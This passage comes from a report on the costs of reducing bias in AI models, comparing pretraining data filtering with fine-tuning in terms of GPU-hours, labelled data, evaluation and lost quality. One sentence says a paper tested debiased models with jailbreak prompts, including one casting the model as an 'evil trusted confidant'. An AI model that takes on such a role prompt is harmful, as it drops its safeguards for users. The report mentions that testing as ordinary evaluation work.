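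Adding text can take less compute than filtering. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the text added to align the model made up about 0.55% of the training mix. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is about 35 of the 6,300 GPU-hours of pretraining, not counting the work of writing the text. In another version, an extra stage focused on this text took 1,900 GPU-hours, but according to the paper, the overhead came from padding, most of which better packing of the data would remove.

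A developer can group similar images before rebalancing them. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that computing the embeddings needed for this took about 24 GPU-hours for LAION-400M, and developers can reuse them in later experiments.

Finding a good mix of data takes more computing time than applying it. *LinMix* (2026), which concerns general performance rather than bias, tested mixes on sets of 1,024 or 2,048 small models. Each small model took between 0.2 and 2.6 GPU-hours to train, compared with 1,700 for a model with 4 billion parameters. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, enough to train 30 of the larger models. A developer looking for a less biased mix could need a similar search, because the effects of the data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared were hard to predict.

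#### The cost of post-training

In *EngGPT2*, post-training took less than 2% of the GPU-hours, but other developers use much more. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning four times in parallel to compare learning rates, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at their price of $2 per hour. After the first release, they continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, using about 113,000 more GPU-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from smaller runs and suggests that reinforcement learning should take a growing share of the total budget as that budget rises.

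Very little of this spending is for reducing bias. A developer that already runs these stages can add some balanced examples, or filter a corpus it was going to use anyway, with almost no extra computation. Fixing a problem is expensive when the developer finds it late. If the correction belongs in supervised fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat the preference optimisation and reinforcement learning that followed, or add a separate correction at the end and check that it hasn't damaged what the model learned in those stages.

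### Data and labour

A fine-tuning set can be tiny, as the experiment with ten examples showed, but a small set isn't always cheap. Ohm points out that fine-tuning relies more on clean, labelled data, and that skilled people are expensive to hire. Ohm thinks fine-tuning data can cost more than the far larger pretraining datasets, though the pretraining datasets carry a risk of lawsuits over copyright and privacy.

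A program generated the 750 sentences in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* by filling in 18 templates, which took almost no labour. Menke and Hagendorff wanted text from real publications, which was harder to get. They planned to use a collection of tweets, but Twitter had closed its academic access. They also planned to use an existing list of 169,298 news articles, but could retrieve only 54% of them because many were behind paywalls, blocked by region or gone.

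Filtering a pretraining corpus also requires labelled data to train the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 labelled documents for their classifier, starting from scientific papers that experts had already sorted, and Rathi and Radford used 128,000 documents for theirs. A developer filtering for stereotypes would first have to decide what counts as one. Even for document quality, which is a broader category, *Gaperon*'s classifier reached an F1 of only 75%.

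Some of this work is the same at either stage. Görge and colleagues would have needed the same word lists, stereotype filter and checks to treat a pretraining corpus. But a team can't read enough of a 4-trillion-token corpus to catch most problems, as it can with 750 sentences.

### Evaluation

Likelihood tests take little compute, since CrowS-Pairs has only about 3,000 sentences to score. Testing what a model produces takes more. *LightFair* used 500 images for each of 80 occupations, 40,000 in total, to measure gender bias in one image generator. For Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning took 36 hours, and evaluating the checkpoints and choosing among them took about 12 more. Trhlik and colleagues left out a standard set of language tasks because it took two to three hours per model and they had many checkpoints to score.

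The fine-tuning in *I CAN Debias* (2026) ran on a single H200 processor, but testing a model with ordinary prompts may not be enough. The paper also tests models with jailbreak prompts, including one that tells the model to act as the user's "evil trusted confidant".

Comparison runs widen the gap between fine-tuning and pretraining. A fair test trains both a treated model and an untreated control on each of several random seeds, so three seeds require six runs. Six of the three-hour fine-tunes take 18 GPU-hours. Six BERT pretraining runs take more than 3,000, and six runs the size of *EngGPT2* would cost about €2.8 million. This is probably why so many of the pretraining results in earlier sections come from a single run. A developer can filter a corpus for about 1% extra, but measuring the filter's effect on the full-sized model requires pretraining a second model on the unfiltered corpus.

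Trhlik and colleagues' small model brings six runs down to about 180 GPU-hours, which makes it practical to discard poor methods early.

### Lost quality

A cheap correction can still make a model worse. Menke and Hagendorff measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ only in an identity term, such as "gay" or "straight". A score of 50 is neutral, and higher scores mean more bias against LGBTQIA+ people. For gender identity, fine-tuning moved Llama 3 8B from 75 to 59 and Mistral 7B from 87 to 44. Gemma 7B went from 75 to 21, slightly further from neutral than before and in the opposite direction.

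The researchers suggest that better training settings might prevent this overcorrection. They used standard settings to limit computing costs and environmental impact, so finding better ones would mean paying for the extra training runs they avoided. They also didn't test whether the models' general abilities suffered.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also increase bias. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used LoRA to train a large Mistral model to identify the gender of members of the European Parliament. F1 fell from 44.9 to 32.1 for women and rose from 72.8 to 75.3 for men. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 63.6% to 61.8%, so a developer who checked only that figure to save money would have missed most of the damage.

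O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering a narrow subject out of the pretraining data did little harm to general performance. The filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. A bias filter might do more harm, because it would remove text about people across every subject.

Mistakes in pretraining also cost more to undo. Ohm argues that repeating a failed pretraining run isn't economically viable, so the developer would have to repair the model by fine-tuning anyway.

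### Who can pay, and how often

Only a model's developer can change its pretraining. Ohm describes developers as gatekeepers for fine-tuning too, because they decide whether to release a model's weights or sell access to a fine-tuning service. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable data and hardware can fine-tune the model. In 2024, Ohm gave the example of a commercial service that would fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 10,000 sentences for $8.

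Labs with little money can now afford to pretrain at least small models. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that a self-described "poor lab" pretrained a model for less than $5,090 on consumer graphics cards, using about 22,500 GPU-hours. Such a lab can choose its own corpus and test ideas about bias, but it can't change the corpus behind a chatbot that millions of people already use. A school or employer that adopts someone else's model has to rely on fine-tuning, prompts and filters.

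Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute when an organisation has many models and many biases to correct. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, separate runs for gender and race each took about 384 GPU-hours, and so did the run that corrected both. Correcting two biases together can therefore halve the compute, but a new image generator would need its own run.

A filtered corpus, by contrast, can serve every model that a developer pretrains on it, and any lasting benefit carries over to versions that other people build from those models. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used about as many GPU-hours as 29 of Menke and Hagendorff's fine-tunes. An organisation that corrected ten language models for three biases separately would exceed that with 30 fine-tunes, although a filter covering three biases would also use more GPU-hours than the original filter. The organisation could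 reuse its fine-tuning data across the ten models but would have to repeat the training and evaluation each time.
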